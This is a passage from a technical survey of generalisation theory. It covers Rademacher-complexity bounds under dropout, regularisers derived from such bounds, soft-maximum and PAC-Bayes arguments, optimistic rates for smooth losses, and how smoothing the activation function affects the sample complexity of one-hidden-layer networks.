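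### Dropout in the complexity term

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, with a new choice for each example. Gao and Zhou (2014), in *Dropout Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, include these random choices in the definition of Rademacher complexity and ask how the bound depends on ρ, the probability of keeping a unit.

For a linear predictor, dropout keeps each input coordinate with probability ρ, so the expected squared length of an input falls from ‖x‖² to ρ‖x‖². The earlier derivation then gives a complexity of at most B·b·√(ρ/n). In a network of depth D, every layer contributes another √ρ, and the bound shrinks by a factor of ρ^(D/2). If dropout removes individual weights as well as units, the factor is ρ^D. With ρ = 1/2 and D = 10, the two factors are 1/32 and 1/1,024. (For ReLU networks the proof omits a factor of 2 per hidden layer, but that factor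 is the same with and without dropout.)

The exponential reduction comes from weaker signals, so it does not by itself explain why dropout helps. Gao and Zhou do not rescale the units that survive, but standard implementations divide them by ρ so that the next layer receives the same input on average. With this rescaling, the expected squared length of a linear predictor's input is ‖x‖²/ρ, and for a ReLU network of depth 10 the same proof gives a bound 32 times larger than without dropout. The theorem also compares training and test loss with dropout switched on in both, whereas practitioners normally switch it off for testing.

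Gao and Zhou also assume that the weights obey the same norm limits with and without dropout. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, object that dropout alone does not enforce such limits. They work out the penalty that it does impose on a network with one hidden layer, trained on the squared loss. If dropout removes hidden units with probability p and rescales the rest, the average training loss under dropout equals the ordinary training loss plus

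(p/(1−p)) · (u₁²a₁² + … + u_m²a_m²),

where uⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to the output and aⱼ is the root-mean-square activation of that unit. This penalty can stay small while the weights grow without limit, if the inputs rarely activate the units concerned.

The penalty does control a different quantity, α = |u₁|a₁ + … + |u_m|a_m, which is at most √m times the root of the sum in brackets. Arora and colleagues prove that the networks with a given limit on α have an expected Rademacher complexity of at most

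2α·√(d/(βn)),

where d is the number of dimensions that the inputs span. The constant β, at most 1/2, is the smallest share of the mean square of any linear function of the inputs that survives a ReLU. No separate limit on the weights is needed.

They tested this on two-layer networks that distinguish the handwritten digits 4 and 7 in MNIST. At every width, a higher dropout rate gave a smaller generalisation gap, and ranking the dropout rates by α/√n gave the same order as ranking them by the gap. So in this case, a regulariser that provably lowers a complexity bound also reduced the gap. The size of the bound is still a problem. The root-mean-square output of a network is at most α, so a network with outputs close to ±1 needs an α of about 1 or more. At α = 1, the complexity term in their guarantee exceeds 4, the largest possible squared error here, unless there are more than 32 training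 examples per input dimension.

In *Dropout Training, Data-dependent Regularization, and Generalization Bounds*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2018) include the effect of the noise inside the maximum by subtracting an offset that grows with the variance the noise causes. Arora and colleagues point out that the resulting theorem compares the test loss with the training loss plus the dropout penalty, so it does not bound the generalisation gap itself.

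### From upper bound to penalty

Zhai and Wang (2018), in *Adaptive Dropout with Rademacher Complexity Regularization*, turned a bound of this type into a training objective. They give every unit its own keep rate and minimise

training loss + λ · (upper bound on the Rademacher complexity)

over the weights and the keep rates together. In the version they mainly use, the bound is a product over layers. Each layer contributes its largest absolute weight multiplied by the sum of the keep rates of the units feeding into it. Lower keep rates reduce the penalty but make the training data harder to fit, so training has to decide which units are worth keeping. On MNIST it kept the pixels in the centre of the image and mostly dropped those at the margins, where there is no digit.

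The table gives their test error rates in per cent. Variational dropout is another method that learns the keep rates. SUBJ and IMDB are collections of text about films.

| Data | No dropout | Dropout | Variational dropout | Rademacher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.01 | 15.16 | 15.03 | 13.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.28 | 41.00 | 39.15 | 38.63 |
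| SUBJ | 11.50 | 10.95 | 10.45 | 10.15 |
| IMDB | 12.18 | 12.02 | 11.82 | 11.83 |

The penalty improved on ordinary dropout everywhere it was tested, but the bound behind it is vacuous. For the MNIST network in the table, with initial keep rates of 0.8 for pixels and 0.5 for hidden units and a largest weight of 0.1 in every layer, the bound is about 21 million. Its size does not affect training, because λ absorbs any constant factor and only the gradient matters. Zhai and Wang also rescale the penalty by hand to offset the effect of layer width. Their experiments support the direction in which the penalty pushes the weights and keep rates, but give no evidence for the value of the bound.

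Lu, Xu and colleagues (2021) depart further from the theorem in *LocalDrop*. They start with local Rademacher complexity, which takes the maximum over only the networks whose outputs have a limited mean square. Proofs of fast rates also restrict the maximum to part of the class. Their upper bound on this complexity contains a term that does not shrink as n grows, which they drop as a constant. They then replace the remaining products over layers with a sum, in which each layer contributes the length of its vector of keep rates times the sum of its smaller singular values. The resulting penalty is reasonable and favours low-rank weight matrices, but it is no longer an upper bound on any complexity.

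### The local Rademacher regulariser

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Regularization of Deep Neural Networks*, take the maximum over networks whose weights lie within a distance r of the trained weights. They bound this local complexity by two terms. One is proportional to r, and they discard it by letting r tend to 0. The other becomes the penalty in their objective:

training loss + λ · |average over signs of (1/n)·(σ₁q₁ + … + σₙqₙ)|,

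where qᵢ is the network's margin on example i. For fixed weights, however, each σᵢ averages to zero, so this penalty is zero for every network, as the complexity of a single function should be.

For each batch of training examples, the algorithm instead draws several sign patterns, takes the absolute value of the signed average for each, and then averages these values. The result is positive, and by Khinchine's inequality its expected value lies between 0.7 and 1 times the root-mean-square margin divided by the square root of the batch size. The procedure therefore penalises large margins. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for several classes, it penalises the differences between the score of the correct class and the other scores. Margin bounds give no reason to use this penalty by itself, since they improve when margins are large relative to the norms.

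Yang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They chose λ = 0.5 using 5,000 held-out training images. For ResNet-18, the penalty raised test accuracy from 93.95% to 94.34% with cross-entropy and from 94.13% to 94.16% with the hinge loss. The test loss fell more clearly, from 0.161 to 0.123 and from 0.153 to 0.128 respectively. This is consistent with the method working by limiting scores, because cross-entropy falls when the network makes its mistakes less confidently, even if no predicted label changes.

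They also trained six networks found by an automated architecture search. The penalty raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average, or about ten test images. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, raised it by about 0.5 points. A vote among the six networks gave the best result, 98.01%, when they were trained with both methods, compared with 97.89% with mixup alone. The penalty's gains are small enough that they could be noise. Even if they are real, they would be weak evidence about Rademacher complexity, because the quantity that training reduced is not a bound on it.

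### Where smoothing can enter

These penalties avoid the maximum by replacing it with something easier to compute. Another option is to smooth it. "Smoothing the complexity term" has no fixed definition, however, and the phrase could refer to a change in any of five places:

- the maximum over functions, which a soft maximum can replace;
- the loss, such as the ramp loss with its two corners;
- the activation function, such as the ReLU with its corner at zero;
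- the inputs, if the predictor averages its output over random perturbations of them;
- the weights or the layers, if noise is added to the weights or to the signals between layers.

The maximum is the most literal choice. For a given sign pattern, let v(f) be the correlation (1/n)·(σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)), so that R(F) is the average of the largest v(f). For a class of N functions and any t > 0, define the soft maximum as

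(1/t) · ln(sum over f of exp(t·v(f))).

The sum is at least its largest term and at most N times that term, so the soft maximum lies between the true maximum and the true maximum plus (ln N)/t. In the earlier example with two training points and three functions, the true maxima for the four sign patterns are 1, 1, 0 and 1. With t = 5, the soft maxima are 1.001, 1.003, 0.139 and 1.001. Their average is 0.786, which exceeds the Rademacher complexity of 0.75 by 0.036, well below the limit of (ln 3)/5 = 0.22.

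The soft maximum is easier to optimise than the true maximum because it is differentiable. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of all N values, while the gradient of the true maximum comes only from the function that attains the maximum and jumps whenever that function changes. But the soft maximum is never smaller than the true maximum, so using it in the generalisation bound can only loosen the bound.

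### Massart's lemma

The soft maximum is still useful in proofs because its average is easy to bound. The lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity and Massart's Lemma* set out the argument in four steps.

1. R(F) is at most the average of the soft maximum. Jensen's inequality moves the average inside the logarithm, as in peeling inside an exponential. Hence R(F) ≤ (1/t)·ln(sum over f of the average of exp(t·v(f))).
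2. The signs are independent, so for each f the average of exp(t·v(f)) is a product of n factors. The i-th factor is the average of exp(tf(zᵢ)/n) and exp(−tf(zᵢ)/n), which is at most exp(t²f(zᵢ)²/(2n²)).
3. Suppose that the outputs of every f have a root-mean-square value of at most r on the sample. The product is then at most exp(t²r²/(2n)). Summing over N functions and taking the logarithm gives R(F) ≤ (ln N)/t + t·r²/(2n).
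4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2n·ln N)/r, which gives R(F) ≤ r·√(2·ln N/n).

This is Massart's lemma, in the form in which *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) uses it to derive bounds from covering numbers.

For a million functions with r = 1 and n = 10,000, the choice of t has a large effect:

| t | (ln N)/t | t·r²/(2n) | Bound on R(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.138 | 0.005 | 0.143 |
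| 526 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.053 |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 0.250 | 0.253 |

At t = 5,000 the soft maximum is within 0.003 of the true one, yet the bound is nearly five times worse than at the best t, because the estimate in step 2 deteriorates as t grows. Even at the best t, the complexity term is 0.105 after the doubling that the generalisation theorem requires. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the million functions separately gave a bound of 0.029 on the entire gap, so using the smoothed maximum gains nothing for a finite class.

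### Infinite classes and averages of predictors

A class of networks with real-valued weights is infinite, and the sum of exponentials over it diverges. The usual remedy is to fix a probability distribution P over the class before seeing the data, and to average under P instead of summing:

(1/t) · ln(average over f drawn from P of exp(t·v(f))).

An average cannot exceed the largest value, so this soft maximum is at most the true one. For the three functions above, with equal probabilities and t = 5, it averages 0.57, while the true complexity is 0.75. The gap can be infinite. The class of all linear predictors w·x, with no limit on ‖w‖ and inputs of length at most b, has infinite Rademacher complexity unless every input is zero. But if P gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the soft maximum averages at most t·s²b²/(2n). Using this bound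 in place of R in the theorem would give a false guarantee for predictors with large weights.

A true statement remains, and the Donsker-Varadhan inequality supplies it. Let Q be any other distribution over the class, which may depend on the data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. It is 0 if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates where P has little mass. For any bounded function h,

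average of h under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of exp(h) under P).

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives a one-line proof. Let P′ be P reweighted in proportion to exp(h). Writing out the definition shows that the right side minus the left side equals KL(Q‖P′), which is never negative.

Now set h = t·v(f) and divide by t. The average correlation under Q is at most KL(Q‖P)/t plus the soft maximum. Steps 2 and 3 of Massart's argument bound the average of the soft maximum by t·r²/(2n), as before. For all distributions Q with a divergence of at most κ, choosing the best t shows that

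Rademacher complexity of the averages under Q ≤ r·√(2κ/n).

*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) proves this for r = 1 and uses the result to derive a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average loss of predictors drawn from Q. *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (2019) credits the approach to Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, who observed that an average under Q is linear in Q, so the theory of linear predictors applies.

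The divergence κ replaces ln N. If P is uniform over N functions and Q puts all its mass on one of them, the divergence is ln N and the bound reduces to Massart's lemma. But if P is continuous, as with real-valued weights, a Q concentrated on a single network has infinite divergence from P, so the bound gives no guarantee for that network.

Suppose the trained weights of a linear predictor have norm 2.3. Let P be the normal distribution above, and let Q have the same spread but be centred on the trained weights. The divergence is then 2.3²/(2s²). With n = 10,000, losses between 0 and 1, and s = 1, the complexity term is 0.046, the same as in the earlier linear bound with a radius of 2.3, inputs of length at most 1 and a ramp of width 1. However, the new guarantee covers predictors with random noise in their scores. On an input of length 1, this noise has standard deviation 1, while the trained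 predictor's scores never exceed 2.3, so the noise may raise the training loss considerably. Reducing s to 0.1 makes the random predictors much more like the trained one but raises the complexity term to 0.46.

Smoothing the maximum changes which predictors the guarantee covers. Recovering a guarantee for a single network requires a further assumption, for instance that the loss varies smoothly with the weights, so that small noise barely changes it. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses smoothness for this purpose. For linear classifiers, its bound is tighter than a Rademacher bound at moderate limits on the size of the weights and comparable at larger ones. This improvement depends on an extra property of the loss, which a soft maximum alone does not provide.

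### A complexity for optimisers

One can also keep the maximum and change what it ranges over. Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, hold the weights fixed and take the maximum over the updates that an optimiser could make next. For a batch of k examples, let ξ(z) be the gradient of the loss on example z minus the average gradient over the whole distribution. Let U be the set of possible updates, which is different for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and for Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate using past gradients. The directional complexity is

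the average, over batches and signs, of the maximum over u in U of |(1/k)·(σ₁ξ(z₁)·u + … + σₖξ(zₖ)·u)|.

The complexity term measures how much gradient noise lies along the directions in which the optimiser can move. Because of the absolute value, it is positive even if only one update is possible, unless there is no noise along that update's direction.

The symmetrisation argument from the generalisation theorem carries over. With probability at least 1−δ, the error of the batch gradient along every update in U is at most

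e = 2·(directional complexity) + M·√(2·ln(1/δ)/k),

where M limits the noise from a single example along any update. Rana and colleagues combine this with a limit c on the curvature term for the update. If g is the batch gradient and η the step size, one update u lowers the expected loss on new examples by at least η·(g·u − e) − η²c/2, apart from a small probability that the batch gradient falls outside the range used to define U.

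Rana and colleagues computed the complexity exactly for a three-parameter network trained on four equally likely data points with noisy labels. In each of six settings, across 1,024 new pairs of runs, the optimiser with the lower average complexity late in training also had the lower average loss. SGD had the lower averages in three settings and Adam in the other three. The settings were picked from preliminary runs in which the two rankings agreed, so the new runs show that the agreement is repeatable but do not show that it is common.

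They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on Wikipedia text by training a small set of added weights. Every ten steps, an adaptive method chose between an SGD update and an Adam update. It scored each by the measured fall in loss on 32 sequences, minus an estimate of the complexity. After 100 updates, the loss per token was 1.087 for the adaptive method, 1.167 for Adam and 1.294 for SGD. Rana and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for these figures. Much of the adaptive method's advantage could come from measuring the fall in loss directly.

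Directional complexity does not bound the generalisation gap. The theorem concerns the progress of one update from fixed weights, on a batch drawn independently of them, and does not compare the resulting network's training and test loss. If the batches come from a fixed training set, as in ordinary training, the theorem tracks the training loss. With bounded gradients and updates, directional complexity also tends to zero as the batch size grows, even for a network memorising random labels.

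## Smoothing the loss function

The ramp loss in the margin bound has two corners, and rounding them off can make the guarantee improve faster with more data. For a loss with Lipschitz constant G, the complexity term is 2G·R, where R is the Rademacher complexity of the scores. For classes of bounded norm, R falls like 1/√n, so the complexity term does too, even if some function in the class has zero loss. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) prove in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* that the term can fall like 1/n in that case if the loss is smooth and non-negative.

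A loss is H-smooth if its derivative with respect to the score has Lipschitz constant at most H. The squared loss (t − y)² has H = 2, although its slope is unbounded and it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The logistic loss has H = 1/4. A rounded ramp that falls from 1 to 0 along half a cosine wave of width γ has H = π²/(2γ²), or about 4.9/γ². (Srebro and colleagues give half this value, a slip that affects only constants.)

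### Small loss, small slope

The argument rests on a lemma about a single function f that is H-smooth and never negative. Between t and another point r, the slope of f differs from f′(t) by at most H·|r − t|. Therefore

0 ≤ f(r) ≤ f(t) + f′(t)(r − t) + H(r − t)².

Choose r = t − f′(t)/(2H). The right-hand side becomes f(t) − f′(t)²/(4H), which cannot be negative, so

|f′(t)| ≤ √(4H·f(t)).

If f were steep at a point where it is almost zero, it would drop below zero before its slope could level out. Integrating the slope more carefully replaces 4H with 2H, and the squared loss then gives equality. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − q), where q is the margin, can be steep where it is almost zero because it has a corner at q = 1. At q = 0.99 its value is 0.01, but its slope has size 1.

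### From the slope to a faster rate

The contraction lemma multiplies R by the largest slope of the loss. A well-trained predictor has small loss on most examples, and hence a small slope there. Let L be the test loss of the predictor that minimises the training loss, and let L* be the lowest test loss in the class. If we could simply replace G with √(4H·L), the Lipschitz bound would become L ≤ L* + 4R·√(H·L), and solving for L would give

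L ≤ L* + 16H·R² + 4R·√(H·L*).

This shortcut is not a proof, because the contraction lemma requires a limit on the slope that holds for every function in the class, including those with large losses. Srebro and colleagues therefore use a local Rademacher complexity, which takes the maximum only over functions with training loss at most r. They bound it in four steps.

1. The lemma on slopes implies that (f(s) − f(t))² ≤ 6H·(f(s) + f(t))·(s − t)² for any two scores s and t.
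2. Take two predictors with training loss at most r, whose scores differ by at most ε on every training example. Averaging step 1 over the examples shows that the root-mean-square difference between their losses is at most ε·√(12Hr). When r is small, a cover of the scores is therefore a much finer cover of the losses.
3. Dudley's entropy integral converts the covering numbers of the losses into a bound on their Rademacher complexity.
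4. The covering numbers of the scores are in turn bounded in terms of R. This goes through the fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points at which the class can produce every pattern of scores above and below some chosen levels, by a set distance.

The result is that the local complexity is at most 21·√(6Hr)·ln^(3/2)(64n)·R. Apart from the constant and the logarithm, √(Hr) has replaced G.

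This limit grows like √r, so it exceeds r when r is small and falls below r when r is large. The two are equal at

r* = 2646·H·ln³(64n)·R².

For a predictor with training loss far above r*, the sampling error is small compared with the loss itself. Below r*, the sampling error may be larger than the loss. A general theorem on local complexities then gives, with high probability and for every function in the class,

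test loss ≤ training loss + 109r* + √(9r*·training loss),

plus smaller terms that depend on δ and the range of the loss. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk, L − L*, is at most

H·R² + √(H·L*)·R.

Srebro and colleagues call this an optimistic rate, because it is fast only if the class contains a good predictor. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and sets H = G = 1, R² = 1/n and n = 50,000.

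| Lowest test loss L* | Lipschitz bound, G·R | Smooth bound, H·R² + √(H·L*)·R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

With the rounded ramp, the same theorem bounds the test error rate by 1.01 times the fraction of training examples with margin below γ, plus a term of order ln³n·R²/γ². The corresponding term for the ordinary ramp is 2R/γ.

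### Why the loss has to be smooth

Smoothness is unnecessary when the number of parameters d is much smaller than n. Earlier work had already shown that any bounded Lipschitz loss then has an excess risk of order d/n when L* = 0, up to logarithmic factors. This result does not help with overparameterised networks, where d exceeds n.

When the dimension can grow with n, a corner in the loss can rule out the fast rate. Srebro and colleagues prove this with an example, given here with a slightly different constant. Let the input be one of 2n perpendicular unit vectors, chosen at random. The label of each vector is +1/√(2n) or −1/√(2n), with the sign fixed in advance but unknown to the learner. A linear predictor of norm 1 predicts every label exactly, so L* = 0. But the learner sees at most half of the signs in n training examples. For any prediction on an unseen vector, the absolute loss averages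 at least 1/√(2n) over the two possible signs. The test loss is therefore at least 1/(2√(2n)) on average, whatever the learning method.

On the same data, a learner that predicts 0 for every unseen vector has a squared loss of at most 1/(2n). The learner knows equally little in both cases, but the squared loss penalises small mistakes far less. Smoothness helps less when L* is positive. A similar construction with noisy labels shows that an excess squared loss of order √(L*/n) is then unavoidable.

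Both rates appear in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Suppose the best weight vector has norm 1, the inputs have average squared length 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and there are 10,000 dimensions. Ignoring constants, the bound on excess risk for the best penalty strength falls like 1/n up to about 100 examples, where it equals the noise variance. It then falls like 1/√n up to about a million examples. Beyond that, a bound based on the dimension is smaller, and the rate returns to 1/n.

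In classification, faster convergence of the smooth loss need not mean faster convergence of the error rate. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (Mahdavi, 2014) shows that smoothing a surrogate loss can weaken its link to the error rate, so the guarantee on the excess error rate may be worse than before even when the excess smooth loss is small.

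### What this offers deep networks

Squaring R helps only if R is small. Even if we ignore all constants except H, the term for the rounded ramp, 4.9R²/γ², is below the ordinary 2R/γ only when R/γ is below about 0.41, where the ordinary term is already below about 0.81. Smoothing the loss can therefore tighten a bound that is already informative, but it loosens a vacuous one. For the network of depth 10 with weight decay of 0.0005, the norm bound on R was about 10⁹, and its square is about 10¹⁸.

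The theorem establishes a rate, but its constants are so large that the bound's numerical value is of no practical use, even when R is tiny. With H = 1, R² = 1/n and n = 50,000, r* is about 178, and the bound multiplies it by 109 to give about 19,000. The Lipschitz bound with G = 1 gives 0.009. At zero training loss, the smooth bound needs about 5 billion examples to fall below 1, and about 4 × 10²⁰ to fall below the Lipschitz bound.

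Smoothing the loss also does not change the class of networks. The local complexity excludes networks with a large training loss but includes every network that fits the training set, however badly it does on new data. If the class is rich enough to fit the training labels and arbitrary labels elsewhere, no bound that holds for all the remaining networks can be small.

R in the smooth-loss bound is also restricted to being the largest value over all possible sets of n inputs. A Lipschitz bound can instead use the complexity on the actual training inputs, which may be much lower. Srebro and colleagues explain that using this lower value in the smooth-loss bound fails for the squared loss in general, citing a counterexample from matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table's missing entries. They suspect it may work for losses that are both smooth and Lipschitz, such as the logistic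 loss.

The huge constants come from the proof for general classes. For linear predictors with a convex loss, Srebro and colleagues obtain much better ones by minimising the training loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². With inputs of length at most 1, a suitable λ gives an expected excess risk of at most

256H·B²/n + √(2048H·B²·L*/n)

relative to any w with ‖w‖² ≤ 2B². At n = 50,000, with H = B = 1 and L* = 0, this is 0.005, for a λ of also about 0.005. The proof does not use Rademacher complexity. It asks how far the trained weights move when one example is replaced, which depends on the gradient of the loss on that example, and the lemma on slopes limits the gradient by the loss. This is a guarantee for weight decay itself, but the penalty has to make the whole objective strongly convex, which it does not do for deep networks in general.

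### Exact constants for Gaussian data

Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, reduce the hidden factor, which they put at 200,000·ln³n, to exactly 1 for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise. Ignoring lower-order terms, they prove that every predictor in the class satisfies

test loss ≤ (√(training loss) + R)².

Here R is the average complexity over samples, not the worst case. For predictors of norm B it is roughly B·√(s/n), where s is the total variance of the inputs. The bound holds for all values of B at once, so one can set B to the norm of the trained predictor. The proof uses Gordon's theorem, which replaces a problem involving a random Gaussian matrix with a simpler one involving two random vectors.

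The constant 1 in front of R² matters when a predictor fits noisy labels exactly. Its training loss is then 0, so the bound on its test loss is R². Fitting noise requires a large norm, so R² may be close to the noise variance σ², the best possible test loss, however large n is. A bound of 2R² would then be about 2σ², which is too large to show that the predictor is nearly optimal.

Zhou and colleagues simulate such a case with 600 examples. One input coordinate has variance 1 and determines the label, apart from noise of variance 0.5. Another 12,000 coordinates are irrelevant and have standard deviation 0.05, so their total variance is 30. The true weight vector has norm 1. Fitting the noise through the weak coordinates adds about 0.5·600/30 = 10 to the squared norm, bringing it to about 11. The bound for exact fitting is then about 11·30/600 = 0.55, with R computed from the weak coordinates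 alone. The lowest possible test loss is 0.5, and always predicting zero gives a loss of 1.5.

For ridge regression, the theory predicts that under such conditions the test loss is nearly flat in λ, if the penalty is weak enough that the trained weights have a larger norm than the true ones. As λ falls, the training loss falls and R rises, and the two changes roughly cancel. In this range, a stronger penalty narrows the generalisation gap by raising the training loss, and leaves the test loss almost unchanged. The simulation agreed with the theory, but it tests only the leading terms. With δ = 0.05, the formal theorem needs about 7,600 examples here before its corrections are small enough for it to apply.

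Exact fitting is harmless here because the noise is spread over many more weak directions than there are examples. The outcome is different when all directions are equally strong. Suppose there are twice as many dimensions as examples, every coordinate has variance 1, the true weights have norm 2 and the noise variance is again 0.5. For large n, the exact fit with the smallest norm has a test loss of 3. The norm-based bound on that loss is 5, which is higher than the loss of 4.5 from always predicting zero. Zhou and colleagues recover the correct value of 3 by taking the maximum only over predictors at a given distance from the true weights.

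### The Moreau envelope

Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, extend the result to other losses through a precise form of smoothing. The Moreau envelope of a loss f with parameter μ > 0 is

f_μ(t, y) = minimum over u of f(u, y) + μ(u − t)².

One may move the score from t to a better value u, at a cost of μ(u − t)². The envelope never exceeds f, and a smaller μ gives more smoothing. The envelope of the absolute loss, for instance, is quadratic near zero and linear further out, which removes the corner. Ignoring lower-order terms again, the main theorem is

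test loss under f_μ ≤ training loss under f + μ·R².

More smoothing shrinks the complexity term but weakens the guarantee for the original loss, by an amount that depends on that loss.

- For the squared loss, f_μ equals f multiplied by μ/(1 + μ). Dividing by this factor gives test loss ≤ (1 + 1/μ)·(training loss + μ·R²). The best choice, μ = √(training loss)/R, recovers the bound (√(training loss) + R)².
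- For a loss with Lipschitz constant G, the envelope is at most G²/(4μ) below f. Choosing μ = G/(2R) gives a complexity term of G·R, half the classical 2G·R.
- A convex H-smooth loss with minimum 0 is itself the envelope of another loss, with μ = H/2. A predictor with zero training loss therefore has a test loss of at most (H/2)·R².

With H = 1, R² = 1/n and n = 50,000, the last bound is 0.00001, where the general theorem gave 19,000.

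Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, explain why square roots appear. They prove that if √f has Lipschitz constant √h, then √(test loss) exceeds √(training loss) by at most √h·R, up to lower-order terms. This is the ordinary Lipschitz bound applied to square roots. The slope of √f is f′/(2√f), so the lemma of Srebro and colleagues means that √f has Lipschitz constant at most √H. Smoothness is sufficient but not necessary for √f to be Lipschitz. For example, the loss (|t| − y)² has a corner at t = 0 when y is positive, but its square root still has Lipschitz constant 1.

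### How far the sharp theory reaches

These exact constants depend on assumptions that trained deep networks do not meet. The inputs must be Gaussian, because Gordon's theorem is about Gaussian matrices, and the labels must depend on only a few linear combinations of the inputs. The 2022 theory covers linear predictors with a single score, which excludes multi-class problems and general two-layer networks. The 2023 extension includes some two-layer ReLU networks, but all their hidden units must share the same input weights and differ only in their offsets, so each network depends on just one linear combination of the inputs.

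Simulations in the 2022 paper suggest that the bounds often hold for other inputs, but the 2023 paper gives a counterexample. In it, x₁ is a standard normal variable, a large block of weak, independent Gaussian coordinates is multiplied by 1 + |x₁|, and the label is (1 + |x₁|)². Treating the inputs as Gaussian with the same covariance predicts a test loss of at most about 12.9 for the smallest-norm exact fit, but no linear predictor without an offset can get below 19.6. The scale of the weak coordinates varies with x₁, and more data does not average this variation away.

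For deep networks, recent fast rates come from restricting the class as well as using a smooth loss. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a Rademacher bound to show that gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches a test loss of order D⁶/(nγ²), up to logarithmic factors, where D is the depth, n is the number of training examples and γ is the margin that the neural tangent kernel can achieve on the data. Earlier Rademacher bounds for deep ReLU networks had a rate of 1/√n. The proof covers only networks that stay close to their starting weights. At depth 10, with n = 50,000 and a generous γ of 1, D⁶/(nγ²) equals 20, whereas a network that outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.69. The theorem also requires a width of order D¹⁶/γ⁸, or about 10¹⁶ for this example.

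*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the best possible rates for the squared loss without a Rademacher bound. It shows that a very wide network with smooth activations, trained by gradient descent, stays close to a kernel method, and then applies the known rates for that method to the network. For a moderately smooth target function, the excess risk falls like n^(−2/3) if training stops after a number of steps proportional to n^(1/3). The width must then grow at least like n² times the input dimension, where n² alone is 2.5 billion at n = 50,000, with a further factor that is exponential in depth.

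## Smoothing the activation function

Smoothing the loss leaves the Rademacher complexity R of the scores unchanged. Rounding off the corner of the ReLU at zero changes the networks themselves, so it can change R. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, study the effect for networks of the form

f(x) = u₁φ(w₁·x) + … + u_mφ(w_m·x).

The hidden weights w₁, …, w_m are the rows of a matrix W, the output weights form a vector u of length at most A, and the inputs have length at most b. Whether the corner matters depends on which norm of W one limits.

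### What the corner costs

Vardi and colleagues state their lower bound in terms of fat-shattering, which also entered the proof for smooth losses. Here a class shatters a set of points with margin ε if it can produce every pattern of scores at least ε above or below a common level. A method that has to work for every distribution needs roughly as many examples as the largest such set contains. (A large Rademacher complexity alone would prove less, since it may only reflect large scores, which a bounded loss ignores.)

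Suppose that W has spectral norm at most B. If φ is the ReLU and the input dimension is high enough, the class can shatter at least a constant times

(ABb)²·m/ε²

points, provided that this number exceeds a constant times 1 + B² + m. With a linear activation, the largest set has only about (ABb/ε)² points at any width, so the factor m comes from the corner.

A random m × m matrix with entries +1/√m and −1/√m shows how this happens. Its spectral norm stays below a fixed constant however large m is, because the signs mostly cancel when the matrix acts on a vector. Taking absolute values makes every entry 1/√m, and the resulting matrix stretches the vector (1, …, 1) by a factor of √m, which is 100 at m = 10,000. Applying the ReLU instead sets the negative entries to zero, which gives a norm about half as large.

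The proof uses this principle to build a network. Given n mutually orthogonal inputs of length b, the network must score 0 on some and at least 2ε on the rest.

1. Give each input in the high-scoring group its own random pattern of m signs. Choose W so that this input feeds +δ into the units where its pattern has a plus and −δ into the others. The remaining inputs feed 0 into every unit.
2. Set every output weight to A/√m. With a linear activation, the contributions would cancel. The ReLU removes the negative half, so the score is about A√m·δ/2.
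3. Because the signs are random, the spectral norm of W is only about δ(√m + √n)/b. The limit B therefore allows a δ of about Bb/(√m + √n).
4. For n ≥ m, the score is then at least about ABb·√(m/n)/4, which stays above 2ε until n reaches about (ABb)²m/(64ε²).

With A = B = b = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1.6 points per hidden unit.

This construction fails for a smooth activation, which is nearly linear close to zero. The sum φ(δ) + φ(−δ) then shrinks like δ², so the score is of order A√m·δ². Since δ is at most Bb/√m and at most Bb/√n, the score is at most of order A(Bb)²/√n, which does not depend on the width.

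The construction needs at least as many input dimensions as points, so it cannot shatter 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions each. Vardi and colleagues leave open how many examples such networks need when the dimension is fixed.

### Limiting the Frobenius norm instead

If B limits the Frobenius norm of W, the corner does no such harm. For any activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and φ(0) = 0, Vardi and colleagues prove that R is at most a constant times

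A·B·b·(1 + ln^(3/2) n)/√n.

The Frobenius norm of W is at most √m times its spectral norm. Substituting this into the bound gives a sample size proportional to m, which matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms.

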